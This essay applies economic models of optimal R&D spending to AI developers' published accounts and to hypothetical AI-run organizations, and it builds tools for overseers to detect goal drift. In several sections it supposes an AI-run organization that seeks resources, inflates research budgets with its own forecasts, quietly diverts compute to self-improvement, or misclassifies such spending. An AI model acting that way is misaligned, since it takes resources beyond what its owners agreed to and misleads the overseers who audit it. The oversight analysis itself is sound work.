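In 1954, the economists Dorfman and Steiner worked out how much a profit-seeking firm should spend on advertising. The same reasoning applies to research, because a firm pays for it once, however many units it sells. The answer depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly demand responds to a change. The research elasticity, a, is the percentage by which unit sales rise when the firm spends 1 percent more on research. The price elasticity, b, is the percentage by which unit sales fall when the firm raises its price by 1 percent.

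Let p be the price, c the cost of making one unit, q the number of units sold and R research spending. Then:

profit = (p − c) × q − R

If the firm raises its price by 1 percent, it earns about 1 percent more revenue on the units it still sells. It also loses b percent of its units, and with each one the margin of p − c. The gain and the loss balance when:

(p − c) ÷ p = 1 ÷ b

If the firm instead spends 1 percent more on research, it pays 1 percent of R and sells a percent more units, each of which earns p − c. The cost and the gain balance when R = a × (p − c) × q. Dividing both sides by revenue, p × q, gives:

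R ÷ (p × q) = a × (p − c) ÷ p

The price condition says that the margin on the right equals 1 ÷ b, so:

research intensity = a ÷ b

Suppose a 1 percent increase in research raises unit sales by 0.3 percent (a = 0.3), and a 1 percent price cut raises them by 2 percent (b = 2). The most profitable research intensity is then a/b, or 15 percent of revenue. A firm that makes each unit for 50 would charge 100, so half of its revenue is margin. With revenue of 1,000 and research of 150, spending another 1.50 on research brings in 3 of revenue and 1.50 of margin, so the firm breaks even on it. If it spent only 100 on research, spending another 1 would add about 1.33 of margin, so it should spend more.

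*The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell 2003), a survey of the field, covers the condition in its discussion of monopoly advertising. The condition leaves out how rivals react, which matters in industries where a few large firms watch each other's products.

The formula is different for research that lowers production costs. If 1 percent more research cuts the cost of each unit by *a* percent, the best ratio is *a* × *c* ÷ *p*, which is larger when margins are thin. Suppose a freight broker's margin is 10 percent of its price, so *b* is 10, and *a* is 0.05 for both kinds of research. The broker should spend 0.5 percent of revenue on research that attracts customers and 4.5 percent on research that cuts costs. An overseer therefore needs to know whether the research is meant to attract customers or cut costs before applying either formula.

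### Cheaper research

The price of research does not appear in a ÷ b. If AI systems halve the cost of each unit of research, the firm buys more of it until the last unit again earns only what it costs. If a stays at 0.3 and b at 2, the firm with revenue of 1,000 would buy about 2.7 times as much research. Its research spending would rise from 150 to about 202 and its revenue to about 1,346, so its research intensity would remain 15 percent.

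Cheaper research alone would not justify a higher ratio for an AI-run organization. Its customers would also have to respond more strongly to research, for instance because cheap experiments had led to products that nobody could develop before. If *a* rose to 0.4, the best ratio would be 20 percent.

Revenue is only a partial check on such claims, because flat revenue would not prove that the research was useless. If every rival gets the same cheaper research and customers simply compare products, each firm might do twice as much research while still spending 150 on it and earning revenue of 1,000.

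### Knowledge that accumulates and decays

Research benefits a firm beyond the year it is done, although the knowledge loses value as rivals catch up and products age. The basic condition leaves out these later benefits. In a more realistic model, demand depends on the firm's whole stock of knowledge, valued at replacement cost. Research adds to the stock, and a fixed percentage of the stock decays each year.

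Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent and knowledge decays by 15 percent a year. Holding one more dollar of knowledge for a year then costs the firm 25 cents. An extra dollar also earns a margin of (a ÷ b) × revenue ÷ stock, by the same reasoning as before. The firm should add knowledge until the cost and the margin are equal, which gives:

stock ÷ revenue = (a ÷ b) ÷ (interest + decay)

With a ÷ b at 0.15, the best stock is 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 60 percent of revenue. The firm must replace what decays and, if its revenue is growing, enlarge the stock at the same rate. Its yearly research spending is therefore the stock multiplied by growth plus decay:

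research intensity = (a ÷ b) × (growth + decay) ÷ (interest + decay)

The table applies this to a firm with revenue of 1,000 and a stock of 600.

| Growth in revenue per year | Replacing decayed knowledge | Changing the size of the stock | Research intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | 90 | −60 | 3% |
| 0% | 90 | 0 | 9% |
| 10% | 90 | 60 | 15% |
| 50% | 90 | 300 | 39% |

When growth equals the interest rate, the ratio is again 15 percent, as in the basic condition. Growth of 50 percent a year can only be temporary, because no market keeps expanding that fast. While it lasts, the firm has good reason to spend more than four times the share of revenue on research that a firm with no growth would, even though customers respond to research the same way at both firms.

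When growth stops, the best ratio falls from 39 to 9 percent. An overseer should therefore worry more about a ratio that stays high after growth ends than about a high ratio during growth. Even after growth ends, a human-run firm's ratio might take several years to fall because the firm wants to keep its researchers.

The formula also relies on a forecast of growth, so an AI-run organization that expected its revenue to grow by 50 percent a year could justify a ratio of 39 percent with its own prediction. Comparing past forecasts with actual sales would show whether such predictions had been reliable. Unexpected growth lowers the ratio at first, as it did at Nvidia when revenue more than doubled and research spending grew more slowly.

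Raising the decay rate to 30 percent increases the best ratio for the firm that is not growing from 9 to about 11 percent, because it has more knowledge to replace. It lowers the ratio for the firm growing by 50 percent from 39 to 30 percent, because knowledge that will soon be worthless is a poor investment. Pakes and Schankerman conclude that faster obsolescence lowers research intensity, but in the accumulation formula this holds only when growth exceeds the interest rate. So an AI-run organization could not justify a high ratio simply by saying that its models go out of date quickly.

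### Technological opportunity and the ability to keep gains

Industries also differ in how easily firms can produce new knowledge and how well they can keep its benefits, which economists call technological opportunity and appropriability. Both influence how much research a single firm wants. Lee (2002), a separate article from the cross-country study of the same year, connects opportunity to the Dorfman-Steiner condition by splitting the responsiveness of demand to research into how much the product improves when the firm spends more on research and how much customers value the improvement.

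Suppose 1 percent more research improves a drug by 0.5 percent, and each 1 percent improvement raises sales by 0.6 percent. Then a is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. In cement, which has been much the same product for decades, the two figures might be 0.1 and 0.2, so a is 0.02. If b is 2 in both industries, the best ratio would be 15 percent for the drug and 1 percent for cement.

A firm's ability to keep the gains from its research affects the ratio through prices. A patent prevents rivals from selling the same drug, so patients and insurers have few alternatives and respond weakly to the price. If b is 1.25, the margin is 80 percent of the price, and an a of 0.3 gives a best research intensity of 24 percent. If copies were on sale and b were 6, the same a would give 5 percent. This helps explain why makers of patented drugs report ratios of around 20 percent and makers of copies spend much less.

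Pakes and Schankerman argue that without some monopoly power, research would earn no private return, because anyone who learned of a discovery could use it. They also assume that a firm earns more from a discovery by using it in its own products than by selling it to others, since information is hard to sell. A discovery is therefore worth more to a firm that expects larger sales. In their model, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises research intensity by a proportion that depends on the interest rate, the decay rate and the lag between research and its use. With 10 percent interest, 15 percent decay and a two-year lag, research intensity rises by about 6 percent, for example from 15 to 15.9 percent.

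In their data, differences in growth accounted for well over half of the variance in research intensity between industries, but very little of it among firms in the same industry. Firms' peculiarities probably average out in an industry's total, which makes the effect of growth easier to see. Measured growth may also be a poor proxy for the growth each firm expected. Either way, faster growth explains a single firm's ratio less well than the formula suggests.

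Measurement and decision errors accounted for only part of the variance within industries, and most of it came from lasting differences between firms. Pakes and Schankerman represent these differences with a number for each firm's ability to keep the gains from its research, but they acknowledge that the number may also reflect how productive that research is. Nobody observes either directly, so an analyst can explain almost any ratio after the fact by assuming that the firm had unusual opportunities. An AI-run organization could do the same, and its explanation would be credible only if it also predicted something measurable, such as higher margins or more successful products.

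### Spare cash and overinvestment

The models so far assume that firms maximize profit. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argues that managers often want their firms to grow past the most profitable size. Growth gives them control of more resources, their pay tends to rise with sales, and a growing firm has more senior posts to offer its staff. The conflict with shareholders is worst when a firm has a lot of free cash flow, which Jensen defines as the cash left after funding every project that earns at least the cost of capital. Managers who spend this money inside the firm also avoid the scrutiny that comes with raising new funds.

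Overspending on research can be hard to notice because it reduces profit only slightly at first. The firm in the basic example earns a profit of 350 when it spends 150 on research. If it spends 200, revenue grows to about 1,090 and profit falls only to 345. If it spends 300, revenue reaches about 1,231, profit falls to about 316, and research intensity rises to 24 percent. A board might well approve the doubled budget, since revenue would rise by nearly a quarter and profit would fall by about a tenth.

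Jensen's main example is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and profits were high even after demand fell and the industry needed to shrink. In 1984, the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. They kept exploring for oil although what they found was worth an estimated 60 to 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought retailers, mining companies and makers of office equipment, with poor results.

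The evidence on research is less favorable to Jensen's argument. Oil companies' stock prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration in 1975 to 1981, but industrial firms' stock prices tended to rise when they announced more investment. Jensen cites similar evidence for increases in research spending, so investors apparently expected most extra research to be profitable. He also makes an exception for fast-growing firms that have profitable projects and no spare cash, because they must regularly persuade outside investors to fund those projects. Today's AI developers resemble these firms more than they resemble the oil companies.

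Richardson tested the argument in 2006 by predicting how much each firm would invest, in research as well as equipment, and treating any spending above the prediction as overinvestment. Overinvestment was concentrated in the firms with the most free cash flow, and firms with activist shareholders appeared to overinvest less. The method sets average overinvestment to zero, so it can identify firms that spend more than similar firms but not an industry where every firm spends too much. The method also uses depreciation to estimate what a firm must spend to maintain itself, an approach that suits machines better than research.

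Bergstresser (2006), in *Discussion of overinvestment of free cash flow*, agrees that firms' investment depends too much on their current cash flow but doubts that Richardson identified the reason. Managers who waste spare cash would produce this pattern, but so would firms that cannot borrow cheaply and must wait for cash before starting good projects, as many young research firms do. An overseer who saw an AI-run organization's research spending rise with its cash balance would face the same ambiguity. Checking whether the extra projects paid off would help resolve it.

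Jensen's remedy is for a firm to borrow money and pay it out to shareholders. The firm must then use its future cash for interest, and lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it does not pay. This would also work on an AI-run organization, because it does not depend on why the organization wants to grow. Debt suits businesses with steady income and few good projects, but it could leave a young organization without enough money for useful research.

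### Research that improves the researcher

In the models so far, research improves products or lowers costs. AI research can also improve the systems that do the research. The accumulation model can include this by supposing that a 1 percent larger stock of knowledge makes each dollar of research f percent more productive. A larger stock then makes it cheaper to replace what decays, so the yearly cost of holding knowledge falls. For a firm that is not growing:

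research intensity = (a ÷ b) × decay ÷ (interest + (1 − f) × decay)

With f at 0.5 and the other values unchanged, the best ratio is about 13 percent instead of 9, so feedback of this strength justifies a moderately higher ratio. The formula no longer gives an answer if a + f is greater than 1, which with a at 0.3 means f above 0.7. Each addition to knowledge then raises sales and research productivity enough to pay for a larger one, so a big enough research program always pays for itself. Only the supply of money and computing power limits spending.

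In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a similar condition for AI development as a whole. They model AI progress as a set of feedback loops. In the main one, better algorithms produce more capable models, which help discover better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, progress speeds up even without more human researchers or computing power. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the feedback from past discoveries alone is well below 1, because new ideas become harder to find.

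They quantify the condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests of AI models. In their estimates, the efficiency of algorithms has doubled about as often as research effort has, and each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration only if a gain of 4.5 points doubled research effort, which means each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

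The available data suggest a weaker effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when the benefits of AI to engineers were uncertain. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speedup from Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also think the effect is growing. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

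Cunningham and colleagues apply the logic of the Dorfman-Steiner condition to research budgets. If a firm minimizes its costs, the share of the budget that goes to an input equals the responsiveness of research to that input. They use this to link AI's contribution to the share of research spending that goes to running AI models as researchers. Older estimates imply that one point on the index is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. At 30 percent, running AI models would have to take up about half of research spending to reach the threshold of 15 percent per point. At 15 percent, it would have to take up essentially all of it.

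No AI developer publishes this share, but it seems to be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it started below 1 percent. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February to about 600 dollars in late August.

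Returns may also fall quickly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that picks the apples within easy reach. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues report, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars a run. Spending on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. An organization that kept paying for agent runs past the point where progress leveled off would be overinvesting in Jensen's sense, whatever its motive.

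Faster AI research also doesn't necessarily lead to more sales. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy, and show that narrow capabilities can accelerate without broad ones. An example would be the freight broker whose model keeps improving on internal tests while deliveries stay the same. Its feedback would be strong, but under the formulas it would have no reason to keep raising its research spending.

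### Assumptions that fail for an AI-run organization

The formulas assume that the organization wants profit, but an overseer of an AI-run organization could not take that for granted. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if a firm does not minimize its costs, its budget shares still show what it believes each input is worth. If an organization's goals had drifted, the shares would show what each input was worth for those new goals.

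Another assumption is that the organization values future income as its owners do. With no growth, the best ratio is 9 percent at an interest rate of 10 percent. An AI system that valued distant income as much as this year's would in effect use a rate of zero, and its best ratio would be 15 percent. The gap is wider with feedback of 0.5, where the best ratio is about 13 percent at 10 percent interest and 30 percent at zero. Extreme patience could therefore look like drift in the accounts, and owners who wanted their money sooner would have reason to treat it as drift.

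Research also needs a clear price. Halving its true cost doesn't change the best share to spend on it, but changing only its price in the accounts changes the recorded share. For example, the firm that spends 150 on research might use 50 of that to run its own AI models, recorded at cost. If it starts recording that use at four times the cost, its recorded research spending doubles to 300 and its ratio rises to 30 percent, even though the research is the same.

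Both responsiveness figures have to be estimated from past data, and an AI-run organization may have little relevant data. Each new generation of models could change how productive its research is before anyone has measured the effect of the previous one. Rivals built on the same AI model might also raise their research budgets at the same time, which would cancel much of the sales gain each expected.

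Jensen's account of managers applies only partly to AI organizations. AI systems have no salaries that rise with sales and no colleagues waiting for promotion, but if they seek resources for other reasons, control over spare cash would still matter to them. Scrutiny by investors would still restrain an organization that needed outside money, but not one that funded research from its own revenue.

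The accumulation formula assumes that a firm can change its research spending at once when its growth changes. This fits AI-run organizations better than human-run firms, because an organization with no research staff to retain could adjust almost immediately. If such an organization stopped growing and its ratio stayed at 39 percent, the ratio would need some other explanation, such as a long contract for computing power.

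## What AI developers' accounts show

AI developers spend a larger share of their revenue on research than almost any established company in drugs, chips, software or defense. Anthropic's research intensity was about 60 percent in the first half of 2026, down from above 100 percent a year earlier. These companies' accounts show how the ratio moves in a business whose main research cost is computing power (compute), but not how an AI-run organization would behave, because people still run them.

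Three developers have published accounts to sell shares. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI's accounts are public only through press reports.

### Anthropic's research spending

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, covered the period up to the end of June. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added the third quarter on 2 November. The 2026 figures are unaudited, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). They were still the latest when the shares began trading (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026).

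Anthropic spent 9.74 billion dollars on research in the first half of 2026, according to a chart caption that the trade magazine Research & Development World displays beside Buntz's *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026). Revenue was 16.29 billion, which gives a research intensity of 60 percent. Research made up 57 percent of the 16.98 billion in operating expense.

Press coverage of the filing focused on revenue, losses and compute, but those figures can be used to set upper and lower limits on estimates of research spending in other periods. Research spending can't exceed operating expense, which equals revenue plus the operating loss. Subtracting the cost of serving customers gives a tighter upper limit. The lower limit is the company's spending on research compute.

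| Period | Revenue (billion dollars) | Operating expense (billion dollars) | Research intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | 0.59 | Below 1,440% |
| 2024 | 0.39 | 3.37 | Below 870% |
| First half of 2025 | 1.16 | 3.30 | 103% to 196% |
| All of 2025 | 4.59 | 12.65 | About 90% to 185% |
| First half of 2026 | 16.29 | 16.98 | 60% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 17.52 | Below 103% |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) is the source for revenue and operating losses up to mid-2026. The upper limit for 2025 excludes $1.5 billion that Anthropic recorded for a copyright settlement with authors. The limits for 2023 and 2024 are too loose to be very useful because Anthropic had hardly any revenue then.

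Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that research costs grew about fivefold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. That would make research spending in the first half of 2025 about 1.95 billion dollars, or 167 percent of revenue. But the outlet estimates that research compute grew by the same multiple, so the fivefold figure may describe compute alone.

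Operating expense is the right total to use here because Anthropic's net loss includes a large item unrelated to its spending. Of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of loans that investors can exchange for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that accounting rules treat this rise as a loss because the company owes the investors something more valuable. Adding the net loss to revenue would give a total of $97 billion, of which research would appear to be only 10 percent.

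### What the research line includes

Anthropic has three main costs, according to Tom's Hardware. Cost of revenue is what it pays to run Claude for paying customers. Sales and marketing includes the cut that cloud platforms take for reselling Claude. Research is mostly compute for training models and studying new ones, plus any internal use of Claude.

Compute accounted for at least $5.93 billion, or 61 percent, of the $9.74 billion spent on research in the first half of 2026. Most of the remaining $3.8 billion presumably went to staff, including pay in shares. In other industries, half or more of research spending typically goes to paying scientists and engineers.

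Because the line includes internal use of Claude, it covers more than research in the statistical sense. Using Claude to design a training experiment is research, but using it to check invoices is not. Anthropic's engineers use Claude heavily. It wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). No published figure separates engineers' use from other internal use.

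Whether to count internal use of AI as research would matter far more in an AI-run organization, where nearly all the work is internal use of AI. Suppose an AI-run freight broker has revenue of 1,000. It spends 50 on improving its models and 120 on running the systems that set prices, sign contracts and answer customers. Its research intensity is 5 percent if it counts only the improvement work and 17 percent if it counts all internal use. A broker run by people would record the same 120 as salaries in its operating costs. An overseer comparing the two companies would first need to exclude the 120 from the AI-run broker's research spending.

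### Research compute against revenue and against all compute

Anthropic does not publish how much it spends on research compute, meaning compute for training, research and internal use. Tom's Hardware estimated the amount by taking the total compute bill and subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and the most that free access to Claude could have cost. For the first half of 2026, that is 8.95 − 2.38 − 0.64, or 5.93 billion dollars. This is a minimum because both subtracted amounts are maximums.

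| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion dollars) | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute (billion dollars) | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Research compute, at least (billion dollars) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Research compute as a share of revenue | 103% | 36% |
| Research compute as a share of all compute | 52% | 66% |
| Research compute as a share of operating expense | 36% | 35% |

The same spending fell by almost two-thirds relative to revenue, rose by more than a quarter relative to all compute and hardly changed relative to operating expense. The first two ratios are linked:

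research compute ÷ revenue = (research compute ÷ all compute) × (all compute ÷ revenue)

In the first half of 2025, research took 51.5 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, and compute spending was 2.00 times revenue, so research compute equaled 103 percent of revenue. A year later, research's share had risen to 66.3 percent, but compute spending had fallen to 0.55 times revenue, so research compute equaled 36 percent of revenue. If compute spending had stayed at twice revenue, research compute would have risen to 133 percent of revenue.

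Compute spending fell relative to revenue because Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand in 2026 far exceeded the forecasts behind those purchases. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Measuring against operating expense gives a third result because Anthropic's other costs, such as partners' fees, grew faster than its compute bill. Compute fell from 71 to 53 percent of operating expense, which offset the rise in the share of compute that went to research.

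When research compute is 103 percent of revenue, investors are paying for the research and can refuse to continue. At 36 percent, customers can pay for it, which removes one outside check. By this measure, Anthropic became less dependent on investors during a year in which its research compute grew fivefold.

The share of all compute used for research shows how an organization divides its most important resource between its customers and itself. If an AI-run organization moved capacity from customers to its own improvement while its prices and sales rose, research spending might fall as a share of revenue, but research's share of compute would rise. That share can also rise for harmless reasons. For example, if an organization has 100 units of compute and customers use 44, it has 56 left for research. If better software lets it serve the same customers equally well with 22, it has 78 left.

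Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to judge a division of compute between research and paying customers. In its filing, the company says it lacks the compute to meet customer demand. In the first half of 2026, it earned $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers, so some of the compute it used for research could have brought in several times its cost within months. The return would have been lower than $6.80 per dollar, because the next customer would pay less than the average and partners take a cut. Anthropic gave up this revenue to build better models, and its investors knew that this was the plan. If an AI-run organization divided its compute the same way without its owners' agreement, that would be a reason to suspect drift.

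Dividing compute between training models and serving customers also makes spending harder to audit. Anthropic runs its compute as a single shared pool, so a cloud provider's invoice shows how much capacity the company bought, but not which of the two uses it went to. An auditor would also need logs of what ran on the machines.

### The third quarter and the price of compute

Anthropic's compute bill rose to 9.86 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile on an investment research site. That was 58 percent of revenue, up from 48 percent in the second quarter. Anthropic says it returned to an operating loss mainly because it spent 5.0 billion dollars on compute bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts, and took 2.0 billion dollars in charges for matching employees' donations.

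The price of short-notice compute could explain the whole rise. If it cost 50 percent more than long-term compute, the same capacity would have cost 3.3 billion dollars under long-term contracts, and compute would have been 48 percent of revenue, as in the second quarter. Anthropic has not published the actual price difference. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about 600 million dollars, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That reduction explains about 2 of the 10 percentage points.

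If research took the same two-thirds of compute as in the first half, research compute rose from about 32 to 39 percent of revenue between the second and third quarters. An overseer could mistake this increase for a decision to do more research. Dividing the cost by the machine-hours used would show whether the company had bought more capacity or paid more for it.

The donation charge distorts research's share of operating expense. If Anthropic spent 10 billion dollars on research in the quarter and recorded the charge outside research, research would be 57 percent of operating expense with the charge and 64 percent without it. Comparisons between periods need to exclude one-off items like this charge and the 2025 copyright settlement.

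Contracts will have a larger effect on the next year's ratios. Anthropic has committed to about 895 billion dollars of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, with 69.8 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. At the third quarter's pace, its annual revenue would be 67.8 billion. If revenue stayed at that pace, all the payments counted as expenses in that year, and two-thirds of the capacity went to research, research compute alone would reach 68 percent of revenue. That is nearly double the ratio for the first half of 2026, and reaching it would take no new decision to spend more on research.

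Revenue will probably keep growing, but more slowly. It rose 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments.

Anthropic also can't easily get out of its computing contracts. According to Tom's Hardware, it owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, and can leave early only if the supplier breaks the contract. Its agreement with SpaceXAI is looser and can be ended with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. If an AI-run organization blamed such contracts for a ratio that stayed high after growth had ended, an overseer could check when the contracts were signed and ask whether the organization had tried to sell the spare capacity.

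### MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI

Epoch AI compiled spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai from their listing documents, and for Anthropic from press reports that predate its filing. The table shows research compute as a share of three totals.

| Company and period | Revenue (million dollars) | Share of revenue | Share of all compute | Share of total expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (press reports) | 4,500 | 91% | 60% | 42% |
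| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 53 | 268% | 79% | 45% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 27 | 678% | 95% | 59% |

The smaller a company's revenue, the higher all three of its ratios are. A developer has to train a model before it can sell one, so in its early years it has few customers to serve and little revenue. The share of expenses varies least, from 42 to 59 percent, while the share of revenue varies more than sevenfold. These figures also leave out research staff. MiniMax spent 48 million dollars on staff of every kind, about a third as much as it spent on research compute, and Z.ai spent 72 million, about two-fifths as much.

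The filing later made it possible to check the press reports about Anthropic. The reported revenue of 4.5 billion dollars was close to the actual 4.59 billion. The estimate of total expenses was less accurate. Epoch AI derived 9.7 billion from a projected loss, but the accounts show 12.65 billion, or 11.15 billion without the copyright settlement. The projected loss excluded depreciation, which probably explains some of the remaining gap. In the filing, research compute was about 37 percent of operating expense without the settlement, not 42 percent. Epoch AI had described its Anthropic estimates as "somewhat speculative".

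OpenAI's figures call for the same caution. The company has filed for a share offering confidentially, so its accounts are not public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from Cape Fear Advisors, reports that an audited statement for 2025 became known through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the *Financial Times* verified it. The newsletter treats the figures as reported rather than filed. They show revenue of 13.07 billion dollars, costs of 34 billion and an operating loss of 20.92 billion.

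Total costs were therefore 260 percent of revenue, which is an upper limit on OpenAI's research intensity. If research made up 57 percent of operating expense, as it did at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, OpenAI's research intensity would be about 150 percent. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI serves many more people for free and may divide its costs differently. Close to half of the 34 billion went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier.

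### Final training runs

Most research compute goes to work other than training the models that customers eventually use. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, made up 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

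For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research compute from the listing documents and estimated the cost of each final run from the number of calculations it needed:

cost = calculations ÷ (chip's peak calculations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training actually achieves. Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia's H800 chip, which can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second. A run of 10²⁵ calculations at 25 percent utilization and 2 dollars per chip-hour would need about 11 million chip-hours and cost about 22 million dollars. At 35 percent and 1.50 dollars it would cost 12 million, and at 15 percent and 3 dollars it would cost 56 million. All these input values lie within the ranges that Denain and Wu considered plausible for the main stage of training. To account for the uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times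 with different values.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which accounted for an estimated 40 percent of the company's final training cost, with a plausible range of 5 to 51 million dollars. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. That figure is too low because it excludes Hailuo from the training runs but not from total research compute.

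Companies behind the leaders may spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The broader finding that final runs take a minority of research compute is more certain. Even if OpenAI's final runs had cost twice the estimate, they would have taken only a fifth of its research compute.

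An overseer can't judge research spending from released models alone. OpenAI spent about 5 billion dollars on research compute in 2024, and only about 500 million of that went into models the public could see. As far as anyone knows, the other 4.5 billion was ordinary exploration, but an organization could classify self-improvement spending the same way. Rules that apply only to large training runs would miss much of this spending, because many small experiments can together cost more than one large run. The overseer would need a list of experiments and the purpose of each.

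### AI developers among the other industries

The registration statement lists Anthropic's industry code as 7372, the American code for packaged software. The software benchmark is 14.6 percent in the 2023 official survey, and the median of the ten large software companies compared earlier is 20 percent. Anthropic's 60 percent is three times that median and higher than that of any of the 35 large companies in that comparison.

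| Company and period | Research intensity | Position among other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 60% | Above Snowflake (49%), the highest of the 35 large companies |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Below 260% | Probably above all 35 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 268% to 521% | Among biotechnology firms without an approved drug |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 678% to 1,122% | Among biotechnology firms without an approved drug |

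For MiniMax and Z.ai, the lower figure includes only research compute, and the higher one includes every expense except the compute used to serve customers. Their true ratios lie in between.

How Anthropic compares with drug makers depends on which companies are included. The largest drug makers spent between 17 and 28 percent of revenue on research in 2024, according to Drug Discovery and Development. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports a wider range for 2025, from about 6 percent at Teva, which makes many generic drugs, to about 163 percent at the vaccine maker Moderna. Moderna has products on the market, so ratios above 100 percent are not limited to young firms with nothing to sell. Anthropic would have been an extreme case among the largest drug makers, but not among the companies IntuitionLabs covers.

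Anthropic also spends more on research in absolute terms than any of the large drug makers. At its pace in the first half of 2026, it would spend 19.5 billion dollars in a year, compared with Merck's 17.9 billion in 2024. Its annual revenue at that pace would be about half of the 64 billion Merck took in that year.

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's ratio resembled that of a biotechnology firm that depends on partners and investors. Twelve months later it was closer to that of an unusually research-heavy software company. It fell by at least 43 points in that one year, whereas the pharmaceutical industry's official ratio took 25 years to rise by 7 points. A benchmark set for AI developers in mid-2025 would have been useless by mid-2026.

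Models of optimal spending don't help much when revenue grows as fast as Anthropic's, which rose about fourteenfold in a year. At that rate, the accumulation formula with the values used earlier gives an optimal research budget of nearly 800 percent of revenue. By that standard Anthropic spends far too little, but almost no ratio would count as excessive at a company growing that fast.

### How far the comparison with AI-run organizations goes

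AI developers, like AI-run organizations, rely more on compute than on staff for their research. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Its headcount had grown by about 170 percent in a year, while its revenue for the preceding 12 months had grown by about 1,200 percent. An AI-run organization would probably have even fewer staff, so its research costs would follow compute prices and the terms of its contracts more closely than salaries. Anthropic's third-quarter accounts are a better guide to those costs than the records of drug or defense companies.

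Anthropic differs from an AI-run freight broker in what it sells. When Anthropic improves Claude, it improves both its product and the system that helps do its research, so its accounts can't separate spending on self-improvement from spending on product development. The broker sells deliveries and could buy a model from a developer, so it would have much less reason to build its own. An R&D ratio of 60 percent would be consistent with the plans of Anthropic's investors but very hard to explain at the broker.

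People also decide the size and purpose of Anthropic's research budget. A company controlled by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and an independent trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders can't outvote either group, so if Anthropic spent more on research than they wanted, they could sell their shares but could not force a change. Anthropic must also balance profit against a public benefit, the responsible development of AI. As with the defense contractors, what counts as drift would depend on whose purposes the company is meant to serve.

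The need for outside funding may not restrain spending much either. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It then raised another $81 billion in its public offering, according to The Tech Portal, and $26 billion from AI suppliers and partners in a private sale. Jensen expected fast-growing firms to justify their projects to investors regularly, but a company with this much cash may not need to do so for some time. However, its purchase commitments are several times larger than its cash, which weakens this argument.

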